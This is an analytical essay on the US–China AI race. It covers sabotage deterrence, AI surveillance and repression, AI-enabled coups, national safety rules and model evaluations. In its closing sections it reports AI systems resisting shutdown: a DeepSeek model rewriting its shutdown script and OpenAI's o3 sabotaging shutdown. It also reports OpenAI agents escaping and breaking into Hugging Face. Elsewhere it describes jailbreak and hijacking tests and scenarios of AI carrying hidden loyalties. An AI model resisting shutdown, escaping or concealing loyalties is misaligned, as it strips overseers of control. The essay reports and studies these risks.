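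1. A state that lets AI improve itself very rapidly will either dominate its rivals or lose control of the AI. Both would threaten the rivals' survival.
2. The rivals can stop this by sabotage, because advanced AI depends on large and fragile data centres.
3. Each state knows this, so none of them makes the attempt.

Sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, whether or not they have adopted it as a policy. Katzke and Futerman treat a rival's attack on American data centres as a danger of racing, while Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of such attacks to maintain stability.

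They propose several ways to keep the threat under control. Governments would set out an escalation ladder in advance, so that a rival could tell a limited act of sabotage from the start of a war. They would build the largest data centres far from cities, so that a strike on one would kill fewer people. They would also have to make clear which projects count as bids for dominance and which are ordinary uses of AI, and perhaps allow some inspections.

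MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in when the threat takes effect. Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack and punishes the attacker. Sabotage has to come before the bid succeeds, because afterwards the rival may be unable to do anything. It must also work. Suppose that a state values a successful bid at 100, a sabotaged one at 40 and the present balance at 60. If sabotage has a chance *s* of stopping the bid, the bid is worth

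100 − 60*s*,

so the threat deters only if *s* is above two-thirds. If the state expects to fall behind anyway, and values restraint at only 45, the rival's sabotage would have to work about 92% of the time. A state that feels cornered is therefore the hardest to deter.

### Can sabotage deter anyone?

One difficulty is detection. A missile test is visible from space, but a developer could start a much more dangerous kind of research in a data centre that has been running for years. Miles Brundage, a contributor to Kreps and colleagues, doubts that outside observation alone could show whether a data centre is doing authorised work. Two other contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, add that civilian and military AI often work in exactly the same way. Delay makes the problem worse, because if capability doubles every month, a rival that needs three months to notice, decide and act will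 face a system eight times as capable as it was at the start.

Supporters of MAIM can answer that a rival doesn't need certainty. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a project of this size could stay secret, and even a moderate chance of discovery could deter a cautious government. But fear of sabotage gives every state a reason to hide its projects, spread them out and protect them, which would make evidence of them harder to get.

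Red lines are even harder to draw. AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies, and it is taking over more of the research every year. MAIM's supporters want to deter this process, but it has no obvious milestone comparable to a first nuclear test. A government that draws the line early would have to attack what looks like ordinary software development, and one that waits for unmistakable evidence may act too late. American companies have continued to automate their research since Hendrycks and colleagues wrote about MAIM, so either they haven't reached the line yet or the threat hasn't deterred them.

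Rendall and colleagues' doubts about whether a rival would attack also apply to MAIM. They think an attack would be most likely once AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself, so the threat may be least credible in the early stages, when sabotage would be safest.

Escalation is the most serious risk. A government whose data centres fail may not know whether it has suffered an accident, a limited attack or the opening move of a war. Karl Mueller, also writing in the volume, stresses that leaders act on what they believe. Even if a disarming nuclear strike were technically impossible, one side's fear that the other was about to manage it could cause a war. But Fearon notes that uncertainty may also make a state slower to start a war, because a state that suspects hackers in its own systems will have less confidence in any complicated operation.

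Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder would help only if both sides understood it the same way. Their proposal to build remote data centres is more practical, because a government could do this alone. But China could respond to an American lead without attacking an American data centre. Ferguson thinks its most obvious move would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and of the chipmaker TSMC. It might not have to invade, because it could start collecting customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leave Washington to decide whether to fight.

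The threat may also be lopsided. A state with better AI can find more security flaws in its rival's systems and fix more in its own. As the leader pulls further ahead, the follower's cyberattacks become less likely to work, until it must choose between launching missiles and not acting. MAIM therefore works best between near equals and becomes more dangerous as the gap widens, even though the follower needs it most then.

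It also works better against a state's bid for dominance than against an AI that has already escaped, because destroying one data centre won't stop a system that has copied itself elsewhere. And it can't prevent rivals from approaching superintelligence side by side, with neither far enough ahead to provoke an attack, in which case both could lose control.

Brundage distinguishes a surprise attack on a rival from a threat to act against anyone who breaks a known safety standard. The threat is more credible because everyone knows what would trigger it and can avoid doing it. He would start with milder penalties, such as cutting off chips or imposing sanctions, and keep force for extreme cases. But states would first have to agree on the standard and on how to verify compliance, and MAIM was supposed to make such an agreement unnecessary.

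The nuclear precedent suggests the same. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) points out that deterrence didn't work alone during the Cold War. The two sides also had early-warning systems, arms-control treaties and ways to verify them, and a separate treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. Washington and Moscow signed several of these agreements while each had thousands of warheads aimed at the other.

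## Whether AI strengthens autocracy more than democracy

The case for keeping democracies ahead depends on what AI does inside a state as well as on what states do to each other. If AI helps autocrats more than elected leaders, an autocracy with the best AI would be a worse prospect than a democracy with the same lead. Nearly all the measurements so far concern facial recognition and other surveillance tools, which are older and much narrower than frontier AI.

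### Police AI and protest in China

The most careful test comes from four economists. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, asked whether facial recognition helps the Chinese police prevent unrest, and whether police contracts help the companies that sell it. They combined three sets of records:

- 9,267 protests, public demands and threats that news media reported in China between 2014 and 2020
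- 28,023 contracts in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies
- the new software that 7,837 such companies registered with the government

Police in China bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Places with unrest might have been expanding their police anyway, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether unrest caused the purchases. When people are protesting somewhere in the country, local thunder and rain affect whether others join in elsewhere, and they are unlikely to affect police purchases in any other way. Unrest predicted by the weather also led to more purchases, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The direction of the effect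 is clear, but its estimated size depends on a random step in the calculation, and the median over 100 runs was 0.24.

The study also used the weather to test whether the AI suppressed protest. Weather that favoured protest increased it less where the police had already bought a lot of facial recognition AI. Each extra standard deviation of police AI weakened the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and by more than half when the police had bought cameras too. Cameras alone made no detectable difference. Neither did AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks, so the result probably doesn't just reflect rich or well-run local governments.

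This second result is weaker evidence of cause than the first. The weather is close to random, but the police chose where to buy AI, and a prefecture that buys a lot of it may also repress people in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked for one of these, police hiring, and it hardly changed the estimate, but they couldn't check for everything. They don't think China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

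Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is the closest anyone in this literature comes to testing the claim that AI lets autocrats rule with fewer human enforcers. It supports only a mild version of the claim, because hiring fewer recruits does not eliminate the police, and officers in desk jobs can still refuse orders.

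Protest in China has meanwhile kept increasing. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites the China Dissent Monitor, which counts protests, and calls the gap between what the technology promises and what it delivers hard to ignore. But the two findings are compatible, because protest might have risen faster without the cameras, and cameras don't resolve grievances such as unpaid wages or demolished homes.

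In the two years after a company won its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it registered about ten more software products than before, a rise of 49%. It also became three times as likely to export. Some of the new products were for commercial customers such as shops, perhaps because companies could reuse what they had learned from police video. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, which contradicts the old view that autocracies stifle new technology. However, they describe most of the new products as small inventions. Street video is also of little use for training language models, so this effect may not help China much in developing frontier AI.

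### Surveillance for export

The same four economists studied international sales in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) and found 1,636 deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China sold the most, with 250 deals, followed closely by the United States with 215. The table gives the average number of deals per importing country among the world's 100 largest economies.

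| Seller | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Beraja and colleagues, who studied exports of surveillance AI, found that strong democracies bought twice as much of it as everyone else. Strong democracies are richer and buy more technology of every kind, so the researchers compared surveillance AI with other advanced goods, such as robots. After accounting for wealth and distance, they found that weak democracies and autocracies are about as likely as strong democracies to buy surveillance AI from a given country, but about four percentage points less likely to buy the other goods.

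By the same method, weak democracies and autocracies were 22 percentage points more likely than strong democracies to buy surveillance AI from China, with a margin of error of about 20 points. American sales showed no such difference. Undemocratic governments were also 7 to 10 points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher, but the margin of error is about as large as the estimate.

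Elections deteriorated in undemocratic countries that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Beraja and colleagues think rulers who had decided to tighten their control bought the AI as one of several steps, which also included buying Chinese weapons. They don't claim that the AI caused the decline. They found a similar but less certain decline where such governments bought American surveillance AI during unrest, so rulers with this aim can apparently buy the technology from either country.

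They also report that only 1 of 21 heavy buyers became a full democracy, compared with 5 of 23 light buyers. That gap rests on only six new democracies. If the purchases had made no difference, one or none of the six would still have been heavy buyers about 11% of the time by chance.

Carter and Carter (2025), in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, come closer to isolating an effect. They studied 153 projects by the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. For each recipient, they used countries without such projects to estimate how much digital repression there would have been anyway. In autocracies, Huawei's projects increased online surveillance, internet shutdowns, filtering and the punishment of people for what they posted. Carter and Carter found none of these effects in democracies. Once they accounted for factors such as population, income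 and Chinese aid, they also found that Huawei was no more likely to supply autocracies than democracies, so the difference came from how governments used the equipment.

Two of their cases illustrate this. In Uganda, Huawei engineers helped the police intercept the encrypted messages and track the movements of Bobi Wine, a musician who had become President Museveni's main opponent. Ugandan law forbade this, but nobody could enforce it. Only three countries received more from Huawei than Costa Rica. When Costa Rica's president secretly set up a unit to analyse citizens' confidential data, prosecutors raided the presidential offices, senior officials resigned, and the president closed the unit.

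Most of the money in the study went into communications equipment rather than AI, and the data end in 2017. The repression scores come from V-Dem's experts, who may judge a government more harshly because they know it has bought from Huawei. A University of Chicago thesis, *Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), argues that researchers have greatly overstated China's export of digital repression. Still, the difference the study finds between autocracies and democracies is what one would expect if courts and a free press limit repression.

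Countries between democracy and autocracy may be the most vulnerable. China spent decades building neighbourhood committees and networks of local officials before it added AI, but Carrozza and colleagues note that other governments can now buy parts of such a system ready-made. They therefore expect AI to help rulers who are still dismantling a democracy more than those who finished long ago. Neither export study tests this, because both divide countries into only two groups. However, African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* describes a worrying report on smart cameras in Africa. The report found little independent evidence that crime had fallen, and the cameras tended to appear along protest routes and near opposition activity.

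### What frightened people tell a machine

Autocrats who rule by fear are often poorly informed. Subordinates hide bad news, citizens pretend to be content, and there is no free press to reveal the truth. In the mathematical model of dictatorship in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, the problem gets worse over time. Repression raises what the dictator would lose by falling from power, so the dictator promotes loyal people over competent ones who might have prevented the next big mistake.

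In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), an essay on how AI distorts decisions, Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue that AI can leave autocrats worse informed by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*). AI seems to offer autocrats a way to work out what people want from their messages, purchases and movements, without elections, but a system that learns from people under surveillance learns what they think is safe to say. The ruler acts on its conclusions, people adjust their behaviour, and the system learns from that adjusted behaviour. AI in democracies is biased too, but people who lose jobs to a biased hiring program can find out, protest and sometimes win, whereas rulers in an autocracy may never hear about the mistake.

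Censorship could do the same to language models. China requires generative AI companies to control content and have people review politically sensitive functions. An official who asks such a model why people are angry may get the approved answer. The government could keep an uncensored model for its own use, but that model would still have been trained partly on Chinese text whose authors knew censors were reading.

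Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, add that even an accurate AI system would flag mostly harmless people if real threats are rare. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a real threat to the government, and the system judges 99% of people correctly. In a city of a million, it would flag 99 of the 100 real threats, along with 9,999 harmless people. Only about one flagged person in a hundred would be a threat. The police could ignore the alerts and waste the money spent on the system, or act on them and make thousands of enemies. Raising the threshold for an alert would reduce false alarms, but the police would miss more real threats.

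Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in saying that no amount of computing power can solve this. A system that judged 99.99% of people correctly would flag about 100 threats and 100 harmless people, and more capable AI could then investigate all 200 cheaply. Their other reasons are better: people learn which words and habits attract attention and avoid them, and local officials report whatever their superiors want to see. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly stopped bank depositors from travelling to a protest by switching their covid health codes to red. Anyone in Beijing who trusted the codes would have mistaken a banking scandal for a covid outbreak.

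A regime may also not care much about false alarms. In Xinjiang, the Chinese police feed biometric, medical and location data about the Uyghur minority into the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which helps them choose people to detain. Its cameras are advanced, but it flags people using crude rules, which can take into account a person's facial expression. The false alarms didn't stop the detentions, and if anything, the vague rules made it easier to detain people on a huge scale.

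Surveillance has failed more visibly against large crowds. In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against covid controls, some holding up blank sheets of paper so there were no words to censor. Within weeks Beijing dropped most of the controls, though it also detained some of the protesters. Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who didn't cover their hair, but many women went on defying the rule. The cameras also didn't prevent the mass uprising of January 2026. To survive, the government still needed people willing to fire on the crowds, and its own forces and foreign militias did so, killing possibly more than 30,000 people.

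The information problem is consistent with the findings about the Chinese police. Facial recognition can help police break up small protests while the government becomes worse at noticing why people protest. Such a regime might last longer and also make bigger mistakes. That would be a concern for other countries, especially if the mistakes involved war or the safety of the regime's own AI.

### The same features in democracies

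In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems, four of them run by democracies or companies in democracies. They followed each system from the original idea through testing to daily use, looking for features that could help a government repress people. They had expected these features to vary with the type of regime.

| System | Where and for what | Features that could enable repression |
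|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States; reads car number plates | Cameras in over 6,000 cities; police give vague reasons for searches, so audits achieve little |
| Live facial recognition vans | Britain; find suspects | Police have wide discretion, and no specific law limits them |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam; looks for welfare fraud | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often in tests |
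| Lavender | Gaza; picks targets for the Israeli army | 10% error rate; analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang; flags people for the police | Combines many kinds of personal data; singles out Uyghurs |
| Sfera | Moscow metro; takes payment by face | The police use it to find protesters; the law on biometric data exempts them |

Sania and colleagues found that surveillance systems in both democracies and autocracies gathered data from many sources, lacked clear legal limits, and had safeguards that their users could ignore. They also found a danger in systems that nobody runs centrally. It is clear who is in charge of the system in Xinjiang, but Flock's customers include businesses and homeowners' associations as well as the police. Federal agencies can get around state privacy laws by asking a local officer or a private customer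 for the data.

But similar features led to very different results. China used its system for mass detention, and by 2022 the Moscow police had detained 141 people over protests with the help of Sfera. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck for bias and then abandoned it, making it the only one of the six systems known to have been shut down. The study can't show how often democracies correct themselves like this, because Sania and colleagues looked only for features that enable repression and left those that prevent it for later work. Six systems with such different purposes couldn't support a general estimate anyway. But the comparison does rule out the idea that democracies build a different and safer kind of surveillance.

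A democracy's checks mainly protect the people who can vote, sue or publish there. People in Gaza can't vote in Israeli elections, so those elections gave them no protection from Lavender, the Israeli army's AI targeting system. According to unconfirmed reports, the army has stopped using Lavender, partly because of pressure from abroad.

The checks can also weaken while the cameras stay in place. V-Dem no longer counts the United States as a liberal democracy, so Americans can't safely assume the restraint that Carter and Carter found in other democracies, although the downgrade doesn't show that AI contributed to the decline. Carrozza and colleagues warn that once a government has linked a camera network to its identity records, the next government inherits it, and removing it is slow and politically difficult.

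### How AI could make a coup easier

Surveillance helps a government that is already in power, but more capable AI might also let someone take power, even in a stable democracy. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes three ways this could happen. All three require AI that is better than top human experts at tasks such as planning, hacking and designing weapons.

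The first scenario involves robots that are openly loyal to the head of state. During a crisis with a rival power, an army replaces soldiers with robots, and the head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. Nobody has planned a coup, but the robots may now carry out an illegal order that soldiers would have refused.

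Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. All 20 will go along only about 12% of the time. If the commanders are instead copies of one AI system with the same 10% chance of refusing, they will all make the same choice, and the coup will go ahead 90% of the time. Using AI systems from four independent suppliers would lower this to about 66%. Forethought recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, along with a rule that no one person may direct enough of it to stage a coup.

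Loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company could order the AI systems that do its research to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. That generation would build it into its successors, until some of them were running an army's robots. Researchers have trained models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it. A government's inspectors might not find such a loyalty if the company's AI was much better than their own.

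The third route could begin without robots in the army. A few executives or officials could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, take over military systems or find weaknesses in the constitution. They might need to control only a fraction of the armed forces, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept the rest from intervening.

Forethought doesn't assign probabilities to these scenarios. They depend on people handing over military and government jobs to AI before anyone has good ways to check whom it obeys, and armies are usually cautious about new weapons. But competition weakens that caution and encourages the secrecy that Katzke and Futerman warn about. Forethought would prefer several developers, outside audits and wide access to the best systems, all of which make a lead easier to copy.

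Autocrats also face the threat of AI with hidden loyalties. A general or a company director in China could make the Party's AI secretly loyal to himself, and there would be no free press to expose it.

In democracies, companies can act as a limited check on government. Forethought wants AI developers to write limits into their contracts with governments, and the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department was over such limits, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. These limits are better than none, but voters can't remove a company's directors, and a government that dislikes one supplier's terms can look for another supplier. Limits set in law would be harder to escape, as long as the courts could still enforce them.

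### Where the danger lies

Today's AI most threatens people who already live in autocracies. Their governments use it against critics and minorities, and Carter and Carter's comparison suggests that similar equipment does less harm where courts, legislatures and journalists can intervene. This supports part of the case for keeping democracies ahead in AI. The evidence doesn't establish that AI makes autocracies invulnerable, since the measured effect on protest in China is moderate and Iran's government had to resort to mass killing.

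More capable AI would probably narrow the difference between democracies and autocracies, because the checks that distinguish a democracy depend on people who can refuse, resign or speak out. A president with an obedient army of machines would be about as dangerous as a party leader with one. The danger then comes from anyone who controls AI without effective checks, as the rulers of existing autocracies already do.

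Better evidence could settle at least the surveillance part of this question. Researchers could track one surveillance system as police forces in many countries adopt it at different times, and compare the number of peaceful critics arrested before and after. If arrests rose only where courts and the press were weak, the lack of those checks would explain the increase, and a democracy's lead in AI would be safer as long as its own checks held. If arrests rose just as much in strong democracies, regime type would offer little protection. The United States may provide early evidence, because it already has surveillance cameras and its democracy score has fallen.

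Checking whether a country's legislature or courts can find out whose orders its military AI follows, and can stop illegal ones, is more useful than waiting for comparable data on coups. If no democracy can do this by the time machines replace large numbers of soldiers, the claim that powerful AI is safer in democratic hands will be far weaker.

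## Whether democracies develop AI more safely

AI could cause a disaster that its developer did not intend. A developer might release a model that helps terrorists make a virus, or lose control of one that is still in the laboratory. Supporters of a democratic lead in AI often think democracies are better at preventing such disasters.

### What free institutions could change

Free institutions give people several ways to catch a careless developer. Employees can take a warning to the press, victims can sue, and outside scientists can publish results that embarrass a company or a government. In May 2024, journalists revealed that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms within days. In China, by contrast, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang in January 2020 for warning colleagues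 about what turned out to be covid. A Chinese engineer worried about a model would have to consider such cases before speaking out.

But companies in democracies can lobby, and politicians who face an election soon have little reason to spend effort on a disaster that may be ten years away. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. Much of the industry opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

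A one-party state can overrule companies more easily than a democracy can. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from going public, two days before trading was due to begin. Beijing could use the same power to halt a dangerous training run. It could also order companies to hurry, and few people would dare to object.

The American government can intervene too. The Trump administration has cut off access to one Anthropic model, and in June 2026 it was still debating how to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Developers also compete with one another in both systems, including dozens in China.

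### The rules in late 2026

Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public in China have had to test them and register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) treats this as a checkpoint that could also stop dangerous models. At present it mostly stops unwelcome content. The national standard for the tests lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as inciting people to overthrow the state. The others include discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer.

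Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese regulators still concentrate on content rather than catastrophic risk, and that developers treat safety as a matter of compliance. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. For example, the Chinese government may consider a chatbot safe if it refuses to discuss a massacre.

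The regulator has also published frameworks on frontier risks. The 2024 version mentioned AI that might copy itself and compete with people for control. The 2025 version added the risk of a sudden leap in intelligence and the principle of "preventing loss of control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A third version came out in September 2026. The frameworks aren't binding, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the regulator as using them to keep its influence without rushing into new laws. In May 2026 the regulator also issued guidelines on agents, asking developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour.

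The United States relies on state laws and voluntary promises. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to report serious incidents, protect employees who raise concerns and publish how they assess catastrophic risks. It doesn't let the state block a model's release. A watchdog group soon accused OpenAI of violating the law with a new coding model, which OpenAI denied. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 started a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls it "voluntary, contested, and incomplete". No single American agency is clearly in charge of testing models or deciding on their release, and China also divides responsibility among many ministries.

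The European Union's AI Act has the strictest binding rules on catastrophic risk. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act lets the European Commission enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

| | China | United States | European Union |
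|---|---|---|---|
| Main binding rule | Registration of public AI services | State laws, chiefly California's SB 53 | AI Act |
| Who must comply | Providers of public services in China | Developers that use over 10²⁶ operations to train a model and earn over $500 million a year | Developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, normally those trained with over 10²⁵ operations |
| Duties on catastrophic risk | Few; the frontier framework is voluntary | Publish a safety plan and assessments; report serious incidents | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents |
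| Power to block a release | Yes, by refusing registration | None in California's law | Yes, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Models in internal use only | Exempt from registration | Developers must assess the catastrophic risks | Mostly exempt until a model reaches the market |

Epoch AI roughly estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max used 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in training. That is above the threshold for the European rules on the riskiest models but below the threshold for California's, the main American safety law. A company trailing the leading developers could therefore build a model with dangerous capabilities using too little compute for the California law to apply.

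Europe's rules support the idea that democracies can regulate catastrophic risk, but Europe builds very little frontier AI. The United States, which builds the most of any democracy, has much weaker rules, so being a democracy evidently isn't enough to produce strict safety laws.

### China as an argument against regulation

American opponents of AI regulation often argue that it would help China win. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the race. OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". It rests on three assumptions:

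1. Regulation slows developers down considerably.
2. The speed they gain without it produces a lasting lead.
3. That lead makes the country safer than regulation would.

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, rejects all three. As evidence against a lasting lead, Abiri cites the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, but gaps measured in percent are weak evidence. On the economic effects of regulation, Abiri argues that environmental standards didn't destroy the car industry and helped create Tesla and BYD. But those standards created demand for cleaner cars, and it isn't clear that safety tests would create similar demand for safer AI.

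Abiri's strongest argument is about security. If a model can help a small group design a biological weapon, it is dangerous whichever country leads in AI, and removing the checks on it makes the country less safe. A government could accept this and still reject rules that take up a lot of its companies' time for little benefit.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state regulation, an example of a legislature rejecting a bad argument. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Anthropic argues that close competition with China could make governments reluctant to regulate. But the American campaign against regulation happened while American companies were ahead. A longer lead might reduce the fear of losing, but it wouldn't change companies' interest in avoiding regulation.

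The United States and China can each cite the other as a reason not to slow AI development. When Anthropic's leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, for example, China's state newspaper Global Times dismissed the call as a "Cold War" tactic.

### What tests of the models show

The most widely cited comparison is a September 2025 evaluation by CAISI, the US government's testing centre. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals) was used, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as agents on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

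That is a large difference, but the two groups of models weren't tested under quite the same conditions. CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights itself, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains, so the test left out any filters on DeepSeek's own service. The closed American models came with whatever protections their companies had added. These conditions probably don't explain the whole gap, since the American group included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

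CAISI also isn't neutral. The Commerce Secretary, whose department runs it, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI had tested an earlier DeepSeek model within a week of its release, but that indecision among the department's leaders kept the results from the public for months. Even when a government laboratory in a democracy does good science, it can depend on politicians to publish the results.

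Later tests show a less uniform gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, from the company formerly called Zhipu, refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to turn known software flaws into working attacks without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered far more sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than other Chinese models. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting hacking tasks.

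Chinese testers have found problems too. CAICT, a state think tank, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. Only four were rated "controllable" or "low" risk, the two best ratings, and nine were rated "medium" risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT didn't name the models behind most of the results it reported, so customers can't avoid the worst ones and the companies suffer little embarrassment. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank also found that most coding models had inadequate safeguards against use in hacking.

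Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that tests frontier models and promotes cooperation on safety. It has an interest in showing that China takes safety seriously, but its results are often unflattering. In May 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. A model's safeguards against misuse are therefore a poor guide to whether people could stop the model itself. In August, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the organisation's risk measures had risen severalfold.

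According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published safety evaluations in 2025, though some of the other ten may have run tests privately. Outsiders can't check private tests, and none of the 13 had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that no Chinese company had fulfilled the safety commitments it signed at the Seoul summit the year before; compliance elsewhere was patchy.

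American companies also differ a lot in how safely they develop AI. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, graded companies on their safety practices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored clearly higher than the rest, while xAI and Meta were in the same low range as the Chinese companies. Such large differences between companies under the same laws and the same press are hard to explain if free institutions are the main cause of good practice. A company's leaders and customers probably matter at least as much.

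### What changes when anyone can download a model

Developers of closed models can watch for misuse, add filters and withdraw access. Developers lose this control once they publish a model's weights. Users can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing harmful requests, or remove the internal features that make it refuse. CAISI's test results for GLM-5.2 therefore show only how easy it is to misuse the model through prompts, and a determined user can bypass more of its safeguards by modifying it.

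In November 2026, Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would resist being switched off. The model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters on and in 40% with them off, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Anyone who downloads the model gets it without the filters. Even at the lower rate, there would be about a 72% chance of at least one attempt in ten independent tests. In 2025, the testing group Palisade Research found that an American model, OpenAI's o3, also sabotaged its shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite an instruction to allow it. The tests differ, so the rates don't show which model is safer.

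Open weights also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on American models stopped them from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai. But Z.ai admits that it can't control how people modify its newer model, GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing that model's weights because of the hacking risk.

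Beijing has so far tolerated open releases. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials didn't consider the risk unacceptable. Open models spread Chinese technology abroad, which gives the government a reason to accept some danger. The government may become stricter with the most capable models, as Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* finds signs that rules will vary with the level of risk.

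DeepSeek announced its own such system on 3 December. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes how it will test every model intended for open release without the filters that protect its online service. The tests cover hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area the company compares the model with what is already available:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish it after ordinary safety tests.
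- **L2:** It matches or beats the best open-weight model but falls short of the frontier. An internal ethics committee must approve its release after a further analysis of the risks.
- **L3:** It matches or beats the frontier. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if tests show a sufficient safety margin, and the committee must again approve.

Comparing a new model with existing ones makes sense, because withholding a weak model does little good if a stronger one is free to download. But each open release raises the baseline for the next comparison. If a rival published a dangerous model, an equally dangerous one from DeepSeek could move down a level without becoming any safer. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework had a similar weakness, since it let the company relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

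DeepSeek's committee consists mainly of its own staff, so the policy depends on self-policing. Most American safety policies do too, but American companies also face journalists and courts that can hold them to their promises.

### Accidents and pauses at American companies

The best-documented escapes have happened at an American company, OpenAI. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, it had another incident in September, when a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. 刘 reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards.

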